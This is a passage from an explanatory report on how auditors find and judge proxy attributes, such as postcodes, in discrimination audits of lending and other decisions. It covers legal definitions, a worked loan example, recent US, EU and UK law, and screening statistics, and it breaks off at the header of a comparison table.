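# Proxy attributes in discrimination audits: finding them, judging them and leaving them out of explanations

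## What a proxy attribute is and why auditors look for one

A proxy attribute is a piece of information about a person, such as a postcode, that stands in for a characteristic such as race in a decision about that person. A clerk or a statistical model may make the decision, which may concern a loan, a job, a university place or an insurance premium. Anti-discrimination laws restrict the use of race, sex and similar characteristics in such decisions, and an organisation may respond by removing the race column from its data. Its decisions can still differ by race, because the postcode column carries some of the same information. Auditors look for proxy attributes to find out whether this has happened. Some work for the organisation, others for a regulator or for people who suspect that a model has treated them unfairly.

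Income, education, occupation, credit history and many other attributes correlate with race or sex. Some of them are sensible grounds for a lending decision, so an auditor has to judge the correlated attributes as well as find them.

### Protected, proxy, resolving and context attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. The list varies by statute. For US lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. The law does not always forbid using these attributes. Under the same rule, a statistically sound credit-scoring system may use age as long as it does not count old age against an applicant.

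Proxy, resolving and context attributes are all unprotected, and analysts distinguish them by making a judgement about the decision at hand. A proxy attribute correlates with a protected attribute, and the analyst judges that it does not justify a difference in outcomes. A resolving attribute may differ between groups just as much, but the analyst accepts it as a justification. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) introduced both terms and illustrated resolving attributes with admissions at Berkeley. The college admitted women at a lower overall rate than men, but women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjustment for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Anyone who thinks choice of department justifies the overall difference is treating it as a resolving attribute.

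Every other attribute is a context attribute, which an auditor may still use to describe where a difference occurs. An example could be whether a person applied online or at a branch. An auditor might consider this neither suspect nor an excuse for the gap between two groups, but still want to report that the gap arises mostly among online applicants.

Many writers use "proxy" more loosely. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes. By that definition, a credit score is a proxy for race in the United States, because scores differ between demographic groups. Yet lenders treat credit scores as acceptable, as *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) points out. The narrower sense, which includes a judgement about the correlation, suits an audit better because a feature doesn't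 count as a proxy if the auditor has examined its correlation and accepted it.

The law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from indirect discrimination, which means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, sufficient justification requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary to achieve it. The law accepts far fewer justifications for direct discrimination. The nearest US terms are disparate treatment (direct) and disparate impact (indirect), as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) also notes.

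A lender that turns away everyone from a certain postcode may be discriminating indirectly. If it chose the postcode to keep Black applicants out, the case for direct discrimination is much stronger. Using a proxy can therefore be either direct or indirect discrimination, and the legal tests differ between jurisdictions. The tests for US lending are also changing. The CFPB has removed disparate impact from its credit rules but still bars proxies that a lender designs or applies with intent to discriminate, and two organisations sued over the change in October 2026, as Rouzer reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

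### Redlining, and why deleting the protected attribute fails

Redlining is probably the best-known example of a proxy. American banks and insurers refused to serve particular neighbourhoods because of the race or ethnicity of the people who lived there. In the 1930s a federal body, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities by the risk of investing in property there, and outlined the ones it considered riskiest in red on its maps. Historians still disagree about how much lenders relied on these maps.

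The maps still show that a decision based on an attribute can exclude most of a racial group even when the attribute is a poor guide to any one person's race. About 85% of the residents of the red areas were white, yet those areas contained most African-American urban households. A loan officer who guessed that an applicant was Black only because the applicant lived in a red area would usually have been wrong. But refusing to lend in red areas would have affected most Black households in the mapped cities.

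Redlining meant deliberately avoiding a neighbourhood because of its residents' race. A statistical model can produce a similar pattern without anyone intending it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a model on twenty years of lending records to predict which applicants will have trouble repaying. The records don't include skin colour, but people from the postal code F-67075 often defaulted, so the model learns to treat that code as a warning sign. If most people there belong to one ethnic minority, members of that minority will find it harder to borrow, including those who would have repaid.

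Technically, the training has worked. The algorithm finds and uses whatever predicts default. If default rates in the records differ between groups, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference, as Weerts and colleagues observe, whether or not the data include a column for group membership. Researchers use the term "redundant encoding" for the underlying condition, in which other data already contain the deleted information. A first name on a résumé can reveal sex by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through hundreds of visits that would each reveal little alone.

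Removing only the protected attribute is known as "blindness" or "fairness through unawareness", among other names. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, reports that this approach "finds little favor in the research community" for this reason. But according to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars of US law have assumed that leaving protected characteristics out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone chose the remaining variables in order to do harm. A lender could therefore follow sound legal advice by deleting the protected attribute and still leave the pattern of refusals almost unchanged.

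The scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst object that deleting the proxies as well often removes criteria with a demonstrable and justifiable bearing on the decision. Sharma gives the example of the length of an applicant's credit history, which can help a lender predict repayment but can also indicate the applicant's age, since a person of 25 cannot have thirty years of borrowing behind them. A bank that deleted every attribute of this kind would have little information left on which to base its lending decisions.

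### The loan example

In a small invented dataset, a bank's model decides on 3,200 loan applications, 1,600 from a protected group, here a racial minority, and 1,600 from a comparison group. The model does not receive the applicant's race. It uses two attributes: whether the applicant holds a certain qualification, and whether their postcode is in the north or south of the city.

In the comparison group, 75% of applicants hold the qualification and 75% live in the north. In the protected group, both figures are 25%. Within each group, qualified and unqualified applicants are equally likely to live in the north, so 900 of the 1,600 comparison-group applicants (75% of 75%) have both attributes. The model approves 80% of applicants with both attributes, 50% of those with only one, and 20% of those with neither.

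| Applicants | Approval rate | Comparison group | Approved | Protected group | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, north | 80% | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 |
| Qualified, south | 50% | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Unqualified, north | 50% | 300 | 150 | 300 | 150 |
| Unqualified, south | 20% | 100 | 20 | 900 | 180 |
| **All** | | **1,600** | **1,040 (65%)** | **1,600** | **560 (35%)** |

The bank approves 65% of the comparison group and 35% of the protected group. The usual measure of such a gap is the risk difference, which is the protected group's favourable-outcome rate minus the comparison group's. Here it is −30 percentage points.

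The dataset still contains information about race after race is deleted. Of the 1,600 applicants who live in the north, 1,200 belong to the comparison group, so a guess that a northern applicant belongs to that group would be right three times in four. Postcode and qualification together can reveal more. Of the 1,000 applicants who have neither the qualification nor a northern postcode, 900 belong to the protected group.

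To judge whether the 30-point gap is discrimination, it helps to trace how race could affect approval when the model never receives it. *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes two causal paths for a similar case in college admissions, and both apply to the loans.

One path runs from race to qualification to approval. Unequal schooling, say, leaves fewer members of the protected group with the qualification, which the model favours. The other path runs from race to postcode to approval. Segregated housing leaves fewer members of the protected group in the north, and the model favours northern addresses. In the admissions case, the students' choice of major took the place of the qualification. Wang and colleagues treated the difference that arose through the major as justified, because the major is relevant to admission, and the difference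 that arose through the postcode as indirect discrimination.

A reader who applies those labels to the loans will call the qualification a resolving attribute and the postcode a proxy attribute, and will object to only part of the gap. The bank might reply that it treats any two people with the same qualification and postcode alike, so the whole gap has an innocent explanation. A critic might answer that the qualification has little to do with repaying a loan, and that the bank is penalising people for the schools they were able to attend. All three can accept every number in the table and still disagree about the labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such labels generally have no ground truth and depend on the task and on knowledge of the field.

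### Two other meanings of "proxy"

The literature on discrimination uses the same word for two other things, and an audit can involve both.

In one sense, a proxy is an estimate of race. Lenders rarely observe an applicant's race, so an analyst who wants to compare groups often has to infer it. In US lending, the common methods are Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a surname and an address to estimate the probability that a person belongs to a given group, and a variant that adds the first name. Analysts call the result a proxy for race and use it to compare the model's decisions across groups, but the model need not contain it. The two senses are easy to confuse. When people commenting on the CFPB's rule asked whether lenders could lawfully use "proxy analysis" to check their own compliance, they most likely meant this kind of estimate.

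Estimating a protected attribute introduces errors. Suppose the auditor of the loan model has no record of race and assigns every northern applicant to the comparison group and every southern applicant to the protected group. The model approves 1,100 of the 1,600 northerners and 500 of the 1,600 southerners. The auditor would report a gap of 37.5 points when the true gap is 30, because the postcode used to estimate race also affects approval directly. An estimate can also hide a gap. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that a model's output can be independent of people's estimated group and still depend on their true one.

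"Proxy" can also mean a measurable target that replaces the one a decision-maker wants. Tschantz describes a parole board that wants to know which prisoners will reoffend. No one can observe that, since some offenders escape detection and courts convict some innocent people, so the board's actuary predicts reconviction within five years instead. Reconviction is what the model predicts, whereas a proxy attribute is one of the inputs it predicts from. A replacement target can also be unfair. If the police make more arrests in poor neighbourhoods, arrest records will overstate how much crime their residents commit compared with everyone else.

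A distorted target and a proxy attribute can make each other worse. Ceccon and colleagues tested this on seven datasets by corrupting the training data. They relabelled some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes as bad, removed some of its members, and made group membership easier or harder to infer from the remaining features. They then measured the resulting models on uncorrupted data. Removing members did less harm than the literature had led them to expect, while wrong labels combined with strong proxies could do far more. A plausible reason is that a model can repeat a mistake about a group only if its inputs indicate who belongs to it.

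### The steps of an audit

An auditor who suspects that a proxy attribute lies behind a gap like the one in the loan data can work through five steps:

1. Choose a definition of discrimination, and the groups to compare, before looking at the data.
2. Screen the attributes, singly and in combination, for how well they reveal group membership.
3. Judge which of those links are illegitimate, and class each attribute as proxy, resolving or context.
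4. Test whether the model relies on the proxies, since an attribute can reveal race and have no effect on the decision.
5. Work out how much of the gap has a justification, without letting any proxy count as one.

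## Choosing a definition before looking at the data

An auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the postcode from the same 3,200 loan applications by changing the definition of a proxy. If a proxy is any attribute that correlates with race, the postcode and the qualification are both proxies. If a proxy has to be something the bank chose in order to exclude a racial group, neither is one unless the auditor finds evidence of that aim.

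Auditors have good reason to settle the definition of a proxy first. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure a link between two attributes that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label features as proxies even when they have little overall association with a protected attribute. He imagines a hiring model marketed worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. One of its inputs might have no correlation with a protected attribute across the world, a strong one in the US, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Anyone who picks the population after seeing those figures can reach either verdict, including a company that wants a clean report.

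### The relationships behind the word "proxy"

Tschantz compared the definitions in earlier work and broke them down into seven relationships, which different writers combine in different ways. For the loan postcode, they are:

- Capacity: the postcode can reveal race.
- Proxy use: the model relies on the postcode. A northern applicant's chance of approval is 30 points higher than that of a southern applicant with the same qualification.
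- Target unused: the model does not use race itself.
- Bottom-line impact: outcomes differ by race, here by 30 points.
- Consequential use: the model's use of the postcode produces at least some of that difference.
- Substitution: the model uses the postcode because it does not have race.
- Capacity-induced use: the model uses the postcode because the postcode reveals race.

The loan table alone confirms capacity, use, the absence of race and the gap in outcomes. Tschantz suggests checking for consequential use by comparing the model's results with and without the information in the attribute, for instance by giving everyone its average value. Suppose the bank ignored postcodes and approved applicants at the average of the northern and southern rates. It would approve 65% of qualified applicants and 35% of unqualified ones, or 57.5% of the comparison group and 42.5% of the protected group.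 The gap between the groups would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15, so the use of the postcode is consequential. Retraining the model without postcodes would test the training method instead, and might give a different figure.

Substitution and capacity-induced use concern why the model came to rely on the postcode, and the loan table has no information about that. They are also easy to confuse. A training method that uses every helpful input would use the postcode even if race were also an input. The model might then use the postcode because it reveals race, but not as a replacement for race.

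Tschantz found no combination of the seven that was clearly the right definition. He thinks the term "proxy discrimination" becomes more justified as more of them hold, and as they hold more strongly. Who brings a case can depend on the choice of definition. In 2022, when he was writing, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had a policy of bringing disparate-impact cases only if an employer's whole selection process had an adverse impact. That policy did not bind private claimants, so an employer whose written test screened out more women, but who made up the difference at interview, could face a private lawsuit but not one from the Commission.

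### Association and capacity

Association is the easiest relationship to establish. In the loan data, the correlation between race and postcode is 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between race and qualification is also 0.5.

Almost any interesting attribute correlates at least weakly with race, and even a strong correlation does not necessarily make an attribute a proxy for race. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is not using it as a stand-in for race. The test result is far more closely related to the disease than race is to either.

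Capacity is how accurately an attribute reveals the protected one. An attribute can predict the protected one accurately even when the reverse is not true. At a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, a locker number reveals a member's sex, but knowing the member's sex helps little in guessing the locker number. One definition that Tschantz examines requires each attribute to predict the other. Under that definition, the changing room is a proxy for sex but the locker number is not, which seems odd if the concern is that someone could infer a person's sex from the number.

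An auditor also has to decide whether a proxy can consist of several attributes. A simple proxy is a single column that anyone can inspect, such as a postcode, while a complex proxy is a combination of attributes that may each look harmless. For example, the language a person speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when combined with the country they live in. Weerts and colleagues point out that people who build models may not know that their inputs are linked to a protected characteristic, especially when the link arises only from a combination. An audit that defines proxies as single columns will miss these combinations.

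### Capacity without use

Photographs often reveal skin colour, so a collection of them can stand in for race. Weerts and colleagues use face recognition data to show why this isn't enough for proxy discrimination, because a system trained on such images may or may not use that information in a way that disadvantages a racial group.

If the bank in the loan data had approved 65% of qualified applicants and 35% of unqualified ones wherever they lived, postcode would reveal race just as well as it does now but would not affect anyone's loan. An auditor who looked only at capacity would still report postcode as a proxy, while one who required both capacity and use would not.

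Many features can also count as "used", because some learning algorithms give a little weight to any feature that has even a small association with the outcome. An auditor may have to rank the features by how much they matter, and the ranking depends on what "use" means. Weerts and colleagues describe a model that scores résumés for a software job, giving great weight to years of programming experience and almost none to the subject of the applicant's degree. Changing only the subject would hardly alter the score. But software engineering students write programs during their degrees, so an applicant who had studied that subject instead would have more experience and a higher score. Whether the model "uses" the degree subject depends on whether the auditor counts this indirect effect.

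### Causal paths and common causes

Kilbertus and colleagues do count it. They also restrict proxies to attributes downstream of the protected attribute in a causal diagram, meaning that the protected attribute may affect them directly or indirectly. The loan postcode and the qualification both meet this condition if segregated housing and unequal schooling explain their links with race, so the analyst still has to choose which of them to label a proxy.

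This restriction excludes some attributes that look like proxies. Tschantz describes an employer that wants to avoid hiring people with high healthcare costs, so it asks applicants whether they are willing to collect shopping carts. Willingness is correlated with low healthcare costs because good health contributes to both. Neither causes the other, so the causal definition does not apply, even though the employer is using willingness to select for low healthcare costs.

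The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz instead call an attribute a proxy if it predicts the outcome because of its link with the protected trait. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) retells their example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information. The insurer's algorithm considers whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because members are more likely to have a genetic predisposition to the disease, so it adds no predictive power once an analyst controls for that predisposition.

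Hellman accepts that this is a proxy, but shows that the same test would not count a redlined postcode as one. Her example is a bank whose algorithm has never had access to race and uses postcodes to predict repayment, and as a result disproportionately refuses Black and Latino borrowers. Postcodes also correlate with wealth and income, so they would still predict repayment after the analyst controlled for race. Prince and Schwarcz's definition therefore excludes the attribute that most people would name first as a proxy. This is a serious weakness if the purpose of the audit is to find redlining. The definition is also hard to apply to the loan data, because the table records whom the bank approved and not who repaid.

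### Intent

If the definition of a proxy requires intent, the auditor has to look outside the data for evidence of it. The loan table would be the same whether a manager added the postcode to keep the protected group out or an engineer added every available column without thinking about race.

The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a Massachusetts law that gave veterans lifelong preference for state civil service jobs. The military excluded women from most positions at the time, and Hellman notes that 97.7% of veterans were men, so being a veteran strongly indicated sex. The Court still upheld the law because the legislature, though it knew the law would disadvantage women, had not adopted it for that purpose.

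Intent can also exist without capacity. A lender that means to discriminate might avoid a district in the mistaken belief that most of its residents belong to a minority. A statistical screen would find no link between the district and race. Tschantz observes that authors generally treat intent as making proxy discrimination worse but do not require it.

### When using a related trait is wrong

These definitions conflict partly because people have different reasons for objecting to proxies. Hellman starts from the fact that the law restricts the use of race even when race would help a bank predict something it has good reason to care about, such as repayment. She argues that calling the postcode a proxy for race means saying that people should treat its use like the use of race. The bank would then need a very strong justification, and the postcode's predictive value would not be enough.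 If the postcode is merely a neutral trait with unequal effects, the bank can justify using it much more easily.

Calling an attribute a proxy therefore implies a judgment that a correlation alone cannot justify. One way to justify it is to look at history. Hellman once proposed, and has since criticised, an account on which an attribute is a proxy if it correlates with a protected trait and past discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. That covers the postcode in a city with a history of segregated housing. It probably doesn't cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a perfectly just society. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson goes further and doesn't require a correlation today, only that a chain of causes that began with discrimination explains why the attribute picks out the people it does.

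Hellman concludes that several of these accounts are plausible, and that the only way to choose between them is to ask what the concept is for. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why traits like race deserve protection. Her argument explains why better statistics have not ended the dispute, though it doesn't give auditors a test to run.

The moral arguments that Tschantz collects show how the purpose could guide the choice. Writers who hold that discrimination law exists to prevent bad outcomes for protected groups should care most about the gap in approvals and how much of it the postcode produces. Others hold that nobody should do indirectly what the law forbids them to do directly, so for them it matters whether the model uses the postcode because it reveals race. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole hesitate to condemn a proxy that helps a decision-maker predict accurately and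 whose link with race nobody has noticed, which would lead an auditor to focus on intentional cases. Other legal scholars object that this position rewards ignorance, because a bank that is safe until it learns how its model works has a reason not to find out.

An auditor investigating a possible breach of the law has less freedom to choose a definition, because the law partly determines which one to use.

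### US lending law since July 2026

For nearly fifty years, auditors of US lenders could concentrate on effects. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" for disparate impact. A lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no method with less unequal effects could reasonably meet that need equally well. In the loan example, the auditor could have reported the gap, shown how the postcode contributed to it and left the bank to justify using postcodes.

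The CFPB abolished the effects test in a rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. A lender can now break the regulation by using neutral criteria only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". This standard closely follows a July 2025 memorandum by the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, which Hellman quotes. Because the wording covers advantage as well, a bank that selected postcodes in order to lend to more Black borrowers could be in breach.

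The CFPB based the change on the text of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics but, in the agency's reading, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. Opponents replied that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test, and that agencies and courts had accepted one for decades. The CFPB counted two federal appeals courts that had found disparate-impact liability under the Act and two that had assumed it without deciding, but considered their reasoning too thin to outweigh the text. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it was unclear whether courts would agree with the agency.

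Two groups of plaintiffs have challenged the new rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May, as Consumer Finance Monitor reported. They argue in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the agency contradicted fifty years of congressional, regulatory and judicial authority. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer. An auditor should check the status of both cases before relying on the rule.

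It is also unclear how much an auditor's statistics can now prove. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that a statistical imbalance alone cannot establish disparate treatment. The agency declined and left the question to the courts. An auditor who wants to show intent will probably need design documents, emails or evidence that the bank rejected an equally accurate model with a smaller gap.

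The effects of a neutral rule still matter under other laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. If the 3,200 applications were for mortgages, the protected group could bring such a claim without proving intent. If they were for car loans, the Act would not apply, and the auditor would have to look at state law.

States have different rules, and some are in dispute. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Federal enforcement has shrunk, and the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate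 impact*).

### Direct discrimination by proxy in the EU and the UK

European law does not require intent for direct discrimination. A criterion that never mentions a protected characteristic can still discriminate directly if it is "inextricably linked" to one, in the phrase Weerts and colleagues use. An organisation can hardly ever justify using such a criterion.

The leading example is pregnancy. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to employ a woman because she was pregnant and it feared the cost of her absence. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, even though all the other candidates were women. It was enough for the court that pregnancy could disadvantage only women, although sex is a poor guide to pregnancy because most women are not pregnant at any given time.

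British courts have reached similar results. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but he had to pay and she did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because the criterion itself treated men and women differently, even though the council had meant only to help pensioners.

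The loan postcode matches race much less closely. Of the 1,600 applicants in the south, 400 belong to the comparison group and face the same lower approval rates as their neighbours. A claimant would find it very hard to argue that living in the south is inextricably linked to race, so the natural claim is indirect discrimination.

A neighbourhood can still be the basis of a direct discrimination claim if ethnicity was the reason for choosing it. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company placed its meters about six metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district and at a normal height elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Otherwise it could be indirect discrimination. Weerts and colleagues describe a similar category, in which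 a protected characteristic influences a decision-maker's thinking, perhaps subconsciously. They doubt that this category applies easily to algorithms, because judges developed it from intuitions about human minds.

Weerts and colleagues propose a two-step test for algorithms. A model fails if it contains a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and applies it so that someone is treated less favourably. These steps correspond to capacity and use, but the standard for capacity is much stricter. Because combinations count, a model could in principle fail even if no single column looks suspicious. In the loan data, the combination closest to an inextricable link is having neither the qualification nor a northern postcode, but 100 of the 1,000 applicants in that position are from the comparison group. Weerts and colleagues intend the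 test to identify the clearest cases, and warn that a model that passes may still discriminate directly. They also find the Court of Justice's decisions on such criteria sometimes inconsistent, so an auditor cannot turn them into a numerical threshold.

### Hairstyles

The legal status of an attribute can change while its correlation with race stays the same, as has happened with hairstyles in the US. Locs, braids and cornrows are far more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so an employer that bans them will mostly affect Black workers.

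For decades, federal courts allowed such bans anyway. In 1981 a court in New York rejected a claim by Renee Rogers, a Black employee of American Airlines who wanted to wear cornrows at work. The judge reasoned that she could easily change a braided style. In 2016 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to Chastity Jones, who had lost a job offer in Alabama because she refused to cut her dreadlocks. The court held that federal employment law protected her against discrimination based on traits she could not change, and that a hairstyle was not such a trait, however closely people associated it with race.

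California took the opposite view in 2019 with the CROWN Act, which extended the legal definition of race to traits historically associated with it, including hair texture and styles such as braids, locs and twists. More than twenty other states have since passed similar laws. The US House of Representatives approved a federal version in 2022, but the Senate did not. People can also disagree about what the state laws cover. In 2024 a Texas judge ruled that the state's version did not prevent a school from limiting the length of a Black student's locs.

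English law differs again. In 2011 the High Court heard a case about a London school that had turned away a boy because of his cornrows, which were a family tradition. The court found indirect racial discrimination because the school could not justify its rule.

A ban on locs could thus be lawful in one place, direct discrimination in another and indirect discrimination in a third, even if locs were equally correlated with race in all three. Hellman raises the possibility that a trait that seems to be a proxy for race is actually part of what race is, so that acting on the trait is acting on race itself. This may explain some of the disagreement. California's legislature in effect adopted that position for hair, a choice it could not have made by measuring how many Black people wear locs.

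### The definitions compared

| An attribute is a proxy if... | Evidence needed | What the definition misses |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates with the protected attribute | Both attributes, for people in the relevant population | Links that appear only in combination with other attributes |
| it can reveal the protected attribute, alone or in combination | The protected attribute and all the model's inputs | Whether the model uses the information |
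| it can reveal the protected attribute and the model uses it | The above, and access to the model or its responses | Why the attribute is useful, and whether its use is justified |
| its use produces a gap in outcomes | Outcomes for each group, with and without the attribute's information | Harm at one stage that a later stage offsets |
| it predicts the outcome only because of its link with the protected attribute | Records of the true outcome, such as repayment, for each group | Redlined postcodes that also reflect wealth or income |
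| it lies on a causal path from the protected attribute to the decision | A defensible causal diagram | Attributes linked to the protected one by a common cause |
| past injustice explains its link with the protected attribute | Historical and social evidence | Links with an innocent origin, such as a patients' support group |
| someone chose it in order to favour or exclude a group | Documents, testimony and rejected alternatives | Harm that nobody intended |
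| it is inextricably linked to the protected attribute | Proof that the two correspond almost exactly | Strong but imperfect links, such as most postcodes |

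## Screening attributes for links to a protected group

Screening measures proxy capacity. An auditor can do it without access to the model, using only the applicants' attributes and a record or estimate of each applicant's group. The work has four steps:

1. Obtain group labels, or estimate them.
2. Measure the link between each attribute and the group.
3. Measure how well the attributes reveal the group in combination.
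4. Set thresholds for deciding which attributes need a closer look.

US lenders already screen variables in a similar way. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test for discrimination. Most firms start by reviewing the list of variables and asking whether each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They then look for variables that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", meaning a protected attribute. Many keep green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones cannot be used in a model.

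### Obtaining group labels

The best labels usually come from the applicants. US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and ethnicity, but lenders generally may not do so for other loans. Analysts therefore estimate race, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Black and colleagues found that a CFPB white paper on BISG had encouraged many lenders to test for discrimination without asking customers about their race.

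Suppose census tables show that 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents and 4 in 10,000 of its Black residents. BISG multiplies 0.6 by 1 and 0.4 by 4, which gives 0.6 and 1.6, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 73%. A variant, BIFSG, also multiplies by how common the applicant's first name is in each group.

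Both methods assume that, within a racial group, people's names are unrelated to where they live. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, call this assumption often implausible, since relatives with the same surname may live near each other. They tested BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, assigning each voter to the most probable group. Of the people the method labelled white, 86% had reported being white, and 74% of those it labelled Black had reported being Black. It also labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

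BISG's errors are also systematic. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters and finds that the method often misclassifies members of racial minorities as white if they live in affluent neighbourhoods. This is a problem for a lending audit, because affluent applicants are more likely to get loans.

Many of the lenders in the interviews gave the labels only to compliance staff, so that nobody building a model could put race into it. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model without being allowed to see the analysis that showed why. Black and colleagues also heard that firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

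### Correlation, mutual information and prediction

In the loan data, 75% of the protected group and 25% of the comparison group live in the south. The correlation between race and postcode equals the difference between these shares, 0.5, because half of the applicants belong to each group and half live in the south. The same is true of the qualification.

Correlation is easy to calculate, but it measures only how closely two things follow a straight line. If members of a group mostly have middle incomes and everyone else is either rich or poor, the correlation between income and group membership could be close to zero, even though knowing someone's income would help a lot in predicting membership. Correlation also needs numbers, so to use it for country of birth, an analyst has to turn each country into a separate yes-or-no attribute.

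Mutual information avoids both problems. It measures how much learning one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other. An auditor who knows nothing about a loan applicant has one bit of uncertainty about their group, the same as for a fair coin toss. Learning either the applicant's postcode or their qualification alone removes 0.19 bits.

Mutual information is an average over everyone, so it can understate a link that is very strong for a few people. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. A gay or lesbian person there will almost always be recorded as "never married", while a straight person could be single, married, divorced or widowed. The mutual information between marital status and sexual orientation would be limited, even though the link is nearly certain for gay and lesbian people.

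A third approach is to predict people's group from the attribute and see how well the prediction works. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the loan data, postcode scores 0.75. AUC is also an average, so a value that only 1% of people have can hardly affect it.

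### A test for the most revealing value

Sharma proposes looking for an attribute's most revealing value instead of averaging over all its values, because a complex model can treat people with one particular value differently. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending company that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so the company has a commercial interest in their success.

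His "distributional proxy test" first divides an attribute's values into regions. Each country of birth could be a region, or an analyst could split applicants into ten equal bands by income. The analyst then calculates the protected group's share of each region and flags the attribute if the highest share reaches a threshold, T.

The same T would not work for every group. Suppose it were always 95%. For a group that makes up half the population, a region reaches 95% if its values are 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. This ratio is the Bayes factor, B. For a group that makes up 80% of the population, B would have to be only 4.75, but for one that makes up 3% it would have to be about 614, so the test would rarely flag anything for small minorities.

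Sharma therefore fixes B and calculates T for each group. Bayes' rule states that the odds of belonging to the group, for someone in the region, equal B times the odds for the population as a whole. If π is the group's share of the population, this gives:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, T is 0.95 for a group that is half the population. For a group that is 3% of the population, T is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or 0.37, so the test can flag a value even when most people with that value are outside the group. This makes sense if the concern is redlining, since most residents of the red areas on the 1930s maps were white.

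In the loan data, the protected group makes up 75% of applicants in the south and 75% of those without the qualification. Living in the south and lacking the qualification are each three times as common inside the group as outside it, so each has a Bayes factor of 3. At B = 19, the test would flag neither attribute, even though the model's use of postcodes accounts for half of the gap in approvals. At B = 3, T is 0.75, and both attributes just reach it.

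### How the test compares with averages

Sharma compared his test with five other measures on synthetic data with 10,000 records and a group that made up 20% of the population. He created three kinds of attribute with a known link to the group. In the "smooth ramp", the group's share rises steadily with the attribute. In the "local pocket", members are concentrated in one band near the middle. The third is a yes-or-no attribute that is "yes" for 1% of people, most of them members of the group. With B = 19, the threshold was 0.83.

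These are averages for the strongest links he tested, with a Bayes factor of 100 in the most revealing region. Cramér's V is similar to correlation but works for categories.

| Attribute | Sharma's test | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
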